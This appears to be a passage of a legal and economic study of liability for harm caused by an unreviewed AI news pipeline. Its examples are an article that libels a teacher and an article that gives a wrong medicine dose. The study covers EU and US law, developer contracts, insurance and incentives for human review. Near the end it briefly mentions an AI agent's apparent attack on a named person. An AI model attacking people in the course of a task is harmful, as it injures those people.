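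A manufacturer is liable for defects in its product, including defects in components it chose to build in. The maker of a defective component is also liable, which could include the developer of the model inside a pipeline. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, the injured person can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU. A distributor is liable only if it fails to identify one of these companies within a month of being asked. Software that volunteers develop and share freely is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

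#### Evidence and presumptions

An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Article 9 makes this easier. Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose the evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The order can also cover documents that the defendant has to compile specially. For the fever article, the family could ask for the prompt template, the leaflet as the software received it, the model's draft and any records of similar mistakes.

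A court must presume that a product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. A missing AI label probably would not count as breaking such a rule, because Article 50 of the AI Act is meant to protect readers from deception rather than from harm such as an overdose. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage.

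The court must also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces excessive difficulty proving it despite having received the evidence. Such difficulty can arise when the case would require explaining how an AI system works internally. Defendants may rebut all of these presumptions.

#### Defences

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. This defence does not apply if the defect comes from software, or an update, that the manufacturer still controls. A developer that changes its model every few weeks therefore could not avoid liability for a new fault by showing that the original release did not have it.

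Another defence applies if the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, regardless of what the company itself knew. It is well known in the industry that language models invent facts, so a developer could hardly claim that this defect was undiscoverable, though it might claim that a particular failure was. The directive lets countries remove this defence for some kinds of product.

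A component maker has a further defence if the fault lies in the finished product's design or in instructions given by that product's manufacturer. A developer could use it if the operator had written a template instructing the model to shorten every article to 200 words and leave out the strength of each medicine.

Warnings protect a company less here than they protected OpenAI in Mark Walters's defamation case. Under recital 31, a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe, since the test is the safety the public is entitled to expect. A company also cannot use its terms and conditions to limit what it owes an injured person. Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Their right to claim usually expires ten years after the product went on the market.

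### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. National law would have decided which kinds of harm counted, so the directive could have covered damage to reputation as well as physical injury.

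In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so that October. Technology companies had argued that the new product liability rules were enough. Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, objected that dropping it would leave legal uncertainty and favour the largest companies.

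The withdrawal probably hurts the teacher and the family less than this suggests. A news pipeline is not normally a high-risk system under the AI Act, so the disclosure rules would not have applied to it. A claimant would still have had to prove the company's carelessness, because the presumption covered only the link between that carelessness and the software's output. The proposal's introductory text also excluded cases in which AI only gave information to a human who then caused the damage. The operator could have argued that the parent, who read the article and measured the dose, was that human.

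### Bills in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, so courts in different states can disagree about whether software is a product. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to settle the question nationally. It would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about safety. A company that uses an AI system would be liable mainly if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it.

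As introduced, the bill covers injury to reputation, which makes it broader than the EU directive. It would help the family only if a court agreed that the injury came from the AI system and not from the published article. Operators that build their own pipelines might qualify as developers, while those that rent a finished service could leave most of the liability to its maker. Like the Section 230 bills, the bill will lapse in early January unless both houses pass it first.

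Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from some lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their AI, if the developers publish certain technical information about it. The news site would not benefit, because its readers are not relying on a professional to check the model's work.

### The medicine article

In an American court, the family would probably lose a claim that the article was a defective product. Most courts would follow the reasoning in *Winter*, and a wrong dose is the kind of content Conway's ruling in *Garcia* excluded. A claim that the pipeline was defective has a better chance. Florida, among other states, allows strict liability claims by bystanders, so it wouldn't matter that the family never used the pipeline. They could propose an alternative design that compares every dose with the source and holds the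 article back if the two differ. The operator would reply that the family is still suing over the article's words.

A negligence claim avoids that argument, though the operator would cite the Ninth Circuit's ruling that publishers have no duty to check facts. But Putnam was selling a book that other people had written, whereas the news site's operator set up the system that wrote the article and already had the correct leaflet in its files. If a court treats the operator as the author, the ruling on publishers doesn't decide the case. The operator would also argue that the parent should have read the label on the bottle, which in most states could reduce the damages it pays, at least for the parent's own losses.

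If the family lives in the EU, they could try a strict liability claim by arguing that the pipeline was the product. Whether the new rules apply depends on when the operator started using the pipeline, and the court will probably have to ask the Court of Justice whether the exclusion of information covers generated text. The directive's rules on fault favour the family despite the parent's mistake. Liability may be reduced if the injured person, or someone for whom the injured person is responsible, was at fault, but the injured person is the child, who is not responsible for the parent. If the parent counts as a third party, Article 13 prevents the operator from reducing the child's compensation because of the parent's mistake.

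An ordinary claim based on fault is safer, and the Court of Justice expressly left that route open in *Krone*. Under German law, for example, a person who negligently injures someone's health must pay compensation. A judge could find the operator careless for publishing a dose that nobody had compared with the leaflet, without deciding how to classify the software.

### The teacher's article

Product liability would be of little use to the teacher. Besides the doctrine's traditional limits, a claim in the United States would face a constitutional obstacle. *Gertz v. Robert Welch* requires some fault in defamation cases, and she could not avoid that rule by calling the article a defective product. The Supreme Court rejected a similar attempt to avoid the limits on defamation claims in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). A jury had rejected a well-known preacher's libel claim over a parody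 but awarded him damages for emotional distress. The Court overturned the award, holding that a public figure must also prove a false statement of fact made with actual malice to recover for emotional distress.

Nina Brown's proposal to use product liability for AI defamation could survive *Gertz* if courts asked whether the developer's design was reasonably safe, since that test resembles negligence. But the teacher can already sue the operator for negligence, and the operator's software, not the developer's model, matched the names incorrectly.

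The EU directive excludes her claim more directly. Article 6 allows compensation "only" for the types of damage it lists, and harm to reputation is not one of them. Under Recital 24, economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. Distress counts only if it results from a listed type of damage. Article 3 stops member states from adding harm to reputation to the directive's list, but Article 6 does not affect their defamation laws.

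A medical diagnosis could give her a limited claim. If the accusation caused depression that a doctor certified and that needed treatment, she would have a personal injury under Article 6. She would still have to overcome the exclusion of information. If she succeeded, the operator would owe her the cost of therapy and the wages she lost while ill, but not the wages she lost because her school believed the article.

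## How the loss is divided among developer, operator, host and insurer

A judgment against the operator doesn't settle who bears the cost. The operator may share liability with the developer, or may have promised to cover the developer's losses. It may have insurance, or be unable to pay.

### Shared liability

When several defendants are liable for the same injury, the traditional rule is joint and several liability. The claimant can collect the whole sum from any one of them, but only once. The defendant who pays can then demand contribution, a share of the money, from the others.

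Suppose a jury awards the family in the fever case $60,000 for medical costs and $40,000 for pain and suffering. It holds both the operator and the developer liable and puts 80% of the blame on the operator. Under the traditional rule, the family can collect all $100,000 from the developer, which can then claim $80,000 from the operator. If the operator is bankrupt, the developer bears that loss.

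Most American states have limited or abolished joint and several liability. In a state that has abolished it, the family could collect only $20,000 from the developer and would lose the rest if the operator couldn't pay. California keeps the rule for financial losses but not for pain and suffering, so there the developer would owe $68,000. German law, the GDPR and Directive 2024/2853 follow the traditional rule, which protects the victim better when a defendant is insolvent.

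A party can normally recover contribution only from someone who was also liable to the victim. Section 230 protects an American operator's web host from that liability, so the operator can't recover anything from the host. Another site that copies the story about the teacher may share liability for the damage its copy does, but not for earlier damage.

### The developers' contracts

Companies can change how they divide the loss by agreeing to an indemnity, a promise by one to cover the other's losses. An operator that rents a model usually accepts the developer's standard terms, which leave checking the output to the operator.

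Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer must judge whether an output suits its purpose, including where human review is appropriate, before sharing it. The customer must also warn its own users that factual statements may be false and need checking. Anthropic supplies outputs "as is" and does not promise that they are accurate.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires human review for some uses. For example, a qualified person must review a recommendation about someone's medicine or dose before it reaches anyone who might rely on it. General information that isn't applied to an individual's circumstances is exempt. The fever article is therefore probably exempt, but a chatbot that told a parent how much medicine to give a particular child would need review.

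An earlier version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) listed automatically generated and published journalism as a high-risk use. But it required review only for advice, recommendations and subjective decisions that directly affected people, and encouraged it for other content. The current policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents. The policy's high-risk list no longer includes journalism.

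OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for judging their accuracy. OpenAI's older *Business Terms* said that judging accuracy included human review "as appropriate", a phrase missing from the 2025 agreement. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, go further for the company's own agent features. They make users responsible for whatever their agents share and require them to review the agents' actions and communications to a degree that suits the possible consequences.

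The indemnities that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Cloud offer for a model's output don't cover defamation or physical injury. Anthropic will defend paying customers against claims that outputs infringe intellectual property rights. OpenAI makes a similar promise with six exceptions, including one for customers who ignored or switched off relevant filters or safety features. In 2023 Google Cloud described its indemnity as protection against intellectual property claims, and its *Generative AI Indemnified Services* lists the Gemini models that customers use through Vertex AI. A developer can at least estimate its copyright risk from its training data, but it can't know whom a customer's articles will accuse.

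Anthropic's customers must in turn defend the company against claims related to the data they supply or to uses that break its policy. The teacher's claim fits the first category because the operator supplied the court record and the school's page. A claim over the fever article is less clear because the leaflet was correct. The policy forbids spreading false or misleading medical information, but this rule appears under a heading about disinformation, which suggests that it concerns deliberate deception.

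OpenAI's customers must cover claims related to any application they build on its services, which very likely includes a news pipeline. The 2025 agreement also makes them cover claims related to "Customer Content", whereas the older terms mentioned only input. If that phrase still means both input and output, as it used to, customers now also cover claims about the model's output.

In the fever example, such an indemnity would let the developer demand the full $100,000 instead of $80,000 from the operator, plus legal costs. The operator could resist paying the last $20,000, because American courts are reluctant to make one company pay for another's negligence unless the contract clearly requires it.

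The operator can recover far less from the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI cap most of their liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If each draft costs one cent, the news site pays $7,300 a year and could usually claim no more than that for a bad draft. The cap does not limit what the operator owes when it has to indemnify the developer.

These terms do not bind the teacher or the family, who never agreed to them. They can still sue the developer, and they can use the contract as evidence against the operator. The operator accepted in writing that outputs might be false, so it will find it hard to explain why nobody checked them.

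### Insurance

Most businesses carry general liability insurance. In the standard American form, Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage, while Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. But Coverage B excludes libel by companies whose business is publishing, so a news site needs a separate media liability policy, which typically pays legal costs and damages for libel, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement.

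Media liability policies usually exclude statements the insured knew were false, so the operator could lose cover for a second article about the teacher published after she complained. She could most plausibly claim punitive damages for that same article. Many policies cover only claims reported during the policy period, and a company that doesn't read its mail may miss the deadline. Many also exclude bodily injury, leaving the general liability policy to pay for the fever article.

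In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Form CG 40 48 (ISO, *Exclusion*, 2025) removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, known as Coverage B. A third form applies to separate policies for injuries caused by products and completed work.

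CG 40 47 could therefore remove the news site's cover for the child's injury. CG 40 48 changes little for a publisher, which already had no libel cover under Coverage B. It matters more to a clinic or estate agent whose chatbot libels a competitor, because that business may never have thought it needed media insurance.

CG 40 48 excludes any such injury "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase that many American courts interpret broadly. The exclusion makes no exception for text that a person checked. An operator with similar policy wording might argue that the libel of the teacher arose from the name-matching program, which need not use generative AI, but the insurer would reply that a model wrote the accusation.

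Insurers can choose whether to use these forms. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who represents clients in insurance disputes, said in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that insurers were increasingly filing with state regulators to use them. The law firm Fenwick compares the change to what happened with cyber risk, which many insurers moved from general policies into specialist ones. The newsletter writer insuranceintel, in *ISO Makes AI Excludable*, thinks the market could move to excluding AI by default within a single renewal cycle. None of these sources gives a figure for how many policies now contain the exclusions.

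### When the operator can't be found or can't pay

A person libelled by an anonymous site can sue an unnamed defendant in an American court and ask the court to order the web host or domain registrar to identify its customer. Judges generally first want evidence that the claim is sound, because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech. For a content farm, the advertising company may be the best source for the owner's identity, since the owner needs a working account to receive the ad revenue.

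Even an operator who is easy to identify may never pay if they are abroad. If the teacher wins in Germany and the operator is in Texas, she may be unable to collect. The SPEECH Act of 2010 bars American courts from enforcing a foreign libel judgment unless the foreign law protected speech as well as the First Amendment does, or the defendant would have lost under American law too. An award based on proven negligence might pass this test, but an order granted without proof of fault probably would not. Within the EU, courts in one member state generally enforce judgments from another.

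A small company can also go bankrupt or shut down. But people who commit a wrong on a company's behalf are usually personally liable for it, so the teacher could sue whoever set up the pipeline. If that person goes bankrupt in the United States, the bankruptcy normally wipes out damages for carelessness but not damages for wilful and malicious injury.

This fallback requires a person behind the company. Claims Journal reports that in July 2026 Delaware officials proposed a new kind of company, called the AIC, which would give autonomously run businesses legal personhood. A victim could sue an AIC, but once its money ran out there might be no one else to pursue.

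Directive 2024/2853 allows member states to use compensation schemes for physical injuries when the liable company is insolvent or has disappeared, as Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* explains. The claimant would first have to show that a defective product caused the injury.

The host may then be the only company the teacher can reach. In the EU, a precise complaint can make the host lose the hosting exemption, but it would owe damages only for harm it could have prevented afterward. In the United States, she can only ask the host to remove the page. Many hosts forbid unlawful content in their terms and may agree, especially if a court has already found the page false. Copyright law would give her more leverage than libel law if the site used a photograph she had taken herself, because the host would risk liability by ignoring a formal copyright notice. It could comply,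 though, by deleting the photograph and leaving the text.

### The Take It Down Act

American law is stricter about intimate images. Under the Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, platforms have 48 hours after a valid request to remove an intimate image published without the subject's consent, including an AI-generated fake. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026.

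The Act covers images and video but not text, so it does not help the teacher with a false written accusation of theft. Its removal duty applies mainly to services built around users' posts and excludes sites that mostly publish material their owners have selected. If the news site's software generated a sexual image of her, a social network where readers shared it would have to remove it. The news site itself might have no such duty unless it regularly published images of that kind.

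The Act also makes it a crime to knowingly publish these images, so an operator that never looks at its pages could argue that it did not know. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty, and victims cannot sue a platform under the Act for missing the deadline.

### Federal preemption

Most of the American rules that decide who pays are state law, which Congress can override. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general law overriding state AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

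The order cannot repeal a state law by itself. EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase these laws. It is right about the president, but an agency can sometimes override state law if Congress has given it the authority.

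In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalising developers for unlawful acts that other people commit with their models. Depending on its wording, such a statute could block the teacher's claim against the developer and leave the whole loss with the operator.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would override state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026) and require audits of the leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

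A freeze on laws about AI development would probably not affect ordinary libel and negligence laws, which apply to everyone. It should not affect New York's labelling bill either, because that bill regulates publishers. California's AB 316 is harder to classify because it covers both developers and users of AI. Losing it would matter little to claimants, since blaming the software is a weak defence even without it.

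Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the election won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

### The teacher and the medicine, party by party

The table assumes that the operator is identifiable and solvent. Where the EU has no common rule, the EU column uses German law.

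| Article and party | United States | European Union | Deciding doctrine | How settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher: operator | Liable if she proves negligence and actual injury. Punitive damages are possible if it repeats the story after her complaint. | Must remove the article, without proof of fault. Owes damages if negligent and the harm is serious. | Publication, fault and own content | US: likely, but no ruling on an unreviewed news pipeline. EU: several German courts agree, but no top court has ruled. |
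| Teacher: developer | Probably not liable | Probably not liable, though an injunction is possible if it ignores a warning | Whether supplying a draft counts as publishing it | Open in both |
| Teacher: host | Not liable, even after a complaint | Not liable until it knows of the libel, then only if it fails to act quickly | Section 230; the hosting exemption | Well settled in both |
| Teacher: operator's insurer | A media liability policy may pay. A general policy probably won't. | Depends on the policy | Policy wording and AI exclusions | US: publisher exclusion familiar, AI exclusions new. EU: varies by policy. |
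| Medicine: operator | May be liable for negligence. Strict liability for the article is unlikely. | Probably liable for negligence. Strict liability is doubtful. | Duty of care; whether information is a product | US: the duty to check is contested. EU: negligence fairly clear, software claims open. |
| Medicine: developer | Probably not liable unless a court treats the model as a defective product | Possibly liable if a court looks past the exclusion of information | Product liability for software | Open in both |
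| Medicine: host | Not liable | Not liable, since it would normally learn of the mistake only after the injury | Section 230; the hosting exemption | Well settled in both |
| Medicine: operator's insurer | A general policy may pay unless it contains CG 40 47 or similar wording | Depends on the policy | Bodily injury cover and AI exclusions | US: exclusions largely untested. EU: varies by policy. |

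## Whether liability gives operators a reason to keep human reviewers

The teacher and the child's family receive damages only after the harm has happened. Damages would do more good if the prospect of paying them persuaded the operator to have someone read the articles before publication. No study appears to have measured whether liability leads publishers of AI text to do this. Economists have a well-developed theory of how liability affects precautions, and experiments in other settings show how often people catch an AI's mistakes.

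### Precautions and volume

Judge Learned Hand set out the basic test for negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the employee who should have been aboard was ashore. Under his test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L). Economists refine the test by counting only the part of the loss that the precaution would prevent.

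Suppose a company spends x on precautions, the probability of an accident is then p(x), and an accident does harm h. The total cost to society is x + p(x)h. Each extra euro reduces the risk by less than the one before, so the total is lowest at some level of spending, which economists call x*.

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared the two rules as incentives, setting aside the cost of lawsuits and who can best afford the loss. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm from every accident. Its total cost, precautions plus expected harm, is then the same as society's, so it spends the amount on precautions that minimizes that total. Under negligence, it pays only if it spent less than that amount, so it spends that amount and owes nothing. In theory, both rules lead to the same precautions if courts judge care accurately and every victim recovers the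 damages owed.

Under negligence, a careful company owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it expands until another unit of activity brings it no benefit. According to *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, society would be better off if the company stopped earlier, where the benefit of another unit equals the accident losses that unit adds. Only strict liability makes the company pay for those losses. This difference matters for AI pipelines because another article costs almost nothing to produce.

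American courts usually reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues against the second condition. If courts accepted his view, operators couldn't avoid strict liability by showing that thousands of other sites publish in the same way, though they could still argue that publishing news isn't dangerous in the relevant sense.

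### The news site's sums

All the figures in this example are invented. The news site publishes 730,000 articles a year, and 73 of them, or one in 10,000, seriously harm someone, with an average harm of €20,000 per article. Many other articles contain mistakes that hurt nobody. A review takes ten minutes and costs €4, at €24 an hour including overheads, and reviewers catch 60% of the harmful articles.

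Reviewing every article would cost €2.92 million and prevent €876,000 of harm. Per article, that is €4 spent to prevent an average of €1.20 of harm. Because review costs more than the harm it prevents, an operator that doesn't review every article is not negligent under Hand's formula.

Suppose the operator reviews only the 10% of articles that accuse named people, and that these include all the harmful ones. This review costs €292,000 and prevents the same €876,000 of harm. Each €4 review prevents €12 of harm on average, so skipping it would be negligent. Some harmful articles, such as the fever article, accuse nobody, but the operator could also review medical advice without changing the result much.

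The operator's calculation is different because most victims never recover anything. Some don't see the article or can't find the operator, and many can't afford to sue. If 5% of victims recover, and the operator must pay for any harmful article whether or not someone reviewed it, review saves the operator €43,800. Review costs €292,000, so an operator interested only in money would not pay for it.

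Human review would save operators money if more than a third of victims recovered their full losses, or if only 5% recovered but received more than about €133,000 each. The economic argument for punitive damages is that larger awards in the few successful claims can make up for the many claims that nobody brings. But a libel claimant in the United States usually has to prove actual malice to get punitive damages.

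Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe the same gap in a general model of companies that use AI agents. A company chooses its budget for checking, B, to minimise

C(B) + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − s(B))L.

C(B) is the cost of checking, L is the amount of work the agents do, and s(B) is the share of that work the company can verify. τ measures how closely the agents' behaviour matches what people want, and ℓ is the price the company actually pays for unverified risk. A 5% chance of recovery makes ℓ low, and as ℓ approaches zero, the budget for checking falls to its minimum.

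The model also predicts that companies will check less as AI improves, which is consistent with the example. If better AI cut the number of harmful articles from 73 a year to 24, a €4 review of an accusation would prevent slightly less than €4 of harm on average. Even a court that measured negligence by Hand's formula would then no longer require the review. Catalini and colleagues do not test their theory on data about publishers.

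### Immunity, notice, negligence and strict liability

The table shows how much the operator saves by reviewing accusations under each rule. The review costs €292,000 in every row.

| Rule | Saving if 5% of victims can recover | Saving if all victims can recover | Who bears the harm that reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | €0 | €0 | Victims |
| Liability only after notice | €0 | €0 | Victims, until they complain |
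| Negligence | Up to €73,000 | Up to €1.46 million | Victims |
| Strict liability | €43,800 | €876,000 | Operator |

Immunity from liability removes any reason to review content. It rarely protects an operator's own articles, but because it protects the web host, the host has no financial reason to check them.

A rule based on notice gives the operator a reason to read complaints, but not to review articles before publishing them. Suppose 15 of the 73 victims complain, and taking the page down the same day avoids half the harm to each. That prevents €150,000 of harm for little more than the cost of staffing an inbox.

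A negligence rule can give operators a stronger reason to review than strict liability does. If the court accepts review as reasonable care, an operator that reviews owes nothing, even for the 29 or so harmful articles its reviewers miss. But victims have to prove what went wrong inside a company that may have kept no records. Fewer will win than under strict liability, so review probably saves the operator well under €73,000.

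Strict liability also affects how many accusations the site publishes. The harmful articles that reviewers miss still do €584,000 of harm, or €8 for each accusation published. An operator liable only for negligence will review and publish an accusation if it earns more than the €4 cost of review. Under strict liability with full recovery, the accusation would have to earn more than €12 to cover the remaining harm as well. Under negligence, the operator would therefore publish an accusation that earns €7, although the review and remaining harm cost more than that. Under strict liability, it would not.

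With only 5% of victims recovering damages, strict liability loses most of this effect. An unreviewed accusation would cost the operator €1 in expected damages. Review would cut that to 40 cents but cost €4, so the operator would skip it and publish anything that earned more than €1. Making it easier for victims to recover damages, for instance by requiring the site to name its owner, could therefore encourage review more than changing from negligence to strict liability.

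### The articles that strict liability would suppress

Advertising revenue is a poor measure of what news is worth. An accurate report that a councillor faces a bribery charge might earn €5 but be worth thousands to the town. An operator under strict liability pays for its mistakes but collects only a small part of the benefit its accurate articles bring to readers, so it may drop reports that society would want. The judges in the mushroom-book case had a similar worry. Shavell's comparison works best when a company receives most of the benefit of its activity, as a factory does when it sells its goods.

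Supporters of strict liability can reply that the operator pays damages only for false reports and can reduce their number by comparing dates of birth. But the operator can't tell in advance which accusations are false, so it will treat the expected damages as a cost of publishing all of them. Towns with no other newspaper are the most likely to lose coverage. In the United States, the constitutional requirement of fault in libel law rules out strict liability for most news anyway.

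*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that when an AI agent causes harm, courts compare the fault of the people involved if they can reconstruct how those people and the AI planned the action. Where that evidence is unavailable, pure strict liability serves victims better. Applied to news, an operator would be liable only for carelessness if it kept its sources, prompts, drafts and review notes, and strictly liable if it kept nothing. This would give operators a reason to keep records and limit the pressure on careful sites to drop useful stories. Where the law requires fault, a court could treat missing records as evidence of it.

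### The advantage of not looking

When liability depends on what an operator knew, having a human reviewer can add legal risk. Suppose someone at the news site had read the article about the teacher and written to a manager, "Are we sure this is the same woman?" If the manager published it anyway, the note would be strong evidence of actual malice, and the company would face punitive damages. Without a reviewer, there would be no such note, and the company would face only a negligence claim, or no viable claim if the court treated the teacher as a public official.

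A reviewer's doubts add to a company's legal risk only if it publishes despite them. The company avoids this risk if the reviewer has the power to hold back false articles. But one person skimming thousands of articles will raise many doubts that nobody has time to resolve, so a cursory review may be worse for the company than none.

Human review helps an operator defend against claims that require only negligence. Lawyers writing for Bloomberg Government advise that reviewing sensitive topics such as crime, health and politics can demonstrate diligence, and that disclaimers alone are insufficient. The legal incentive to review accusations is therefore much stronger for a site that mostly covers ordinary people than for one that covers only politicians and celebrities.

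### Ayres and Balkin's objective standards

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, want to remove the legal advantage of not reviewing an AI's output. The law could either presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or ignore intention and ask whether the people who designed and used the program acted reasonably. A claimant who would have to prove that a human defendant was reckless or knew the truth would only have to prove that the people behind the AI acted unreasonably. Where humans already face a higher standard than reasonableness, as trustees do, that standard would apply to AI too. Ayres and Balkin's principle is that replacing a person with an AI should not lower the standard of care that the law expects.

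They apply this to a model that invents a list of crimes. They think it makes no sense to ask whether the model acted with actual malice, and they would compare it to a badly designed product instead of a careless journalist. Its designers should choose training data carefully, filter harmful output, test for risks and keep updating the system. Warnings don't excuse a bad design. A person who prompts a model and publishes the result is still subject to ordinary defamation law, and has to take reasonable steps to verify the output.

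An unreviewed pipeline falls between these cases, because a person wrote the template but software sends each prompt and publishes each answer. If a court treated the software as the prompter, even a senator could win by proving that the operator acted unreasonably. If a person at the site had read and approved the article, the senator would have to prove actual malice. Human review would then lower the operator's legal risk, instead of raising it as it does now.

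This protection would tempt operators to hire someone to approve content without checking it. Courts would therefore need a definition of genuine review. They could use the European Commission's as a model, since it requires checking the facts, although the Commission wrote it for a labelling rule.

A more serious objection is that *Sullivan* protects publishers because fear of lawsuits might silence them. Ayres and Balkin reply that software has no liberty to protect and feels no such fear. They add that the standard is generally the same whether courts justify protection by the speaker's rights or the listener's. Their reply is convincing about the software, but its operator can still be frightened into switching it off or removing politics from its subjects. An American court would probably want a better answer before giving a politician an easier claim against a news site.

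Ayres and Balkin also limit their proposed duty to verify. They think some models may one day make so few mistakes that users can reasonably rely on them, though users couldn't in 2024, when Ayres and Balkin were writing. Their standard would then require less review over time, as Hand's formula does.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) favor using a list of factors to decide when a court should treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They would attribute that conduct to people or companies without making the AI a legal person. Their approach might fit MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh, which had a target and a theme, better than it fits an article that confuses two women with the same name.

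### The reviewer as scapegoat

Hiring a reviewer also creates someone to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When an automated system fails, people may blame the nearest human operator, who had little control over it, rather than the system or its builders.

Elish's examples come from nuclear power, aviation and self-driving cars. During the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators misread the situation because the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in a crucial tank. Headlines blamed human error. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to recognise her as a person. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The local police chief nevertheless suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault and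 that the safety driver might face charges. Uber settled with the victim's family, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

A reviewer could end up in a similar position. If the news site gave one person all 2,000 daily articles, they would have about 14 seconds for each. Nobody could check a dose against a leaflet in that time, so the reviewer would approve the wrong dose, and their name would be on the approval. Elish found that a moral crumple zone is more likely to form when an accident attracts immediate publicity and the operator seems to have had a chance to prevent it. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses, but the technicians could not have known, and the blame went to the manufacturer. The fever article's reviewer would look guilty because they had the leaflet and so seemed able to catch the error.

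Civil law reduces the risk to human reviewers. An employee who carelessly approves a libel can be personally liable, but claimants usually sue the employer, which has more money and remains the publisher. Freelance reviewers face a greater risk because an operator might ask them to sign an indemnity. Elish's article is about blame and does not analyse legal liability. Any reviewer can lose a job or a reputation without a lawsuit.

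*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a useful two-part test of whether a human overseer's role is real. The system's behaviour must respond to the overseer's reasons, and someone must be able to trace that behaviour to a person who understood it and could influence it. A reviewer with 14 seconds per article fails both parts. Four or five reviewers who shared the 200 or so daily accusations, and could each reject an article, would meet both.

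The operator largely controls whether its reviewers rely too much on AI. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help overseers stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on AI. But the deployer controls many causes of over-reliance, such as motivation and how the work is organised. An ordinary news pipeline isn't a high-risk system, but the same observation supports holding the operator responsible when its reviewers miss harmful content.

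### How many mistakes reviewers catch

The 60% catch rate in the example is a guess, and the experiments suggest that the true rate depends heavily on the kind of mistake. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 Americans ten tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions, each next to a figure that they told participants an AI had extracted. The researchers had planted the mistakes. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or altered numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of mistakes that they had to understand the reporting rules to recognise.

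The wrong dose in the fever article most resembles a number from the wrong category, since the volume was correct for a different medicine. A reviewer with the leaflet open might do about as well as Beck's participants. The libel of the teacher is harder to catch because both of its sources were accurate and the name matched, so the reviewer has to know that a matching name is weak evidence of identity.

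Beck and colleagues also asked half the participants to type in the right number whenever they rejected the AI's, and this group rejected fewer. This matters to publishers because an editor who has to rewrite every article they reject has the same reason to reject fewer. Participants sceptical of AI were more accurate than enthusiasts. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, though it was small and few could expect to win it.

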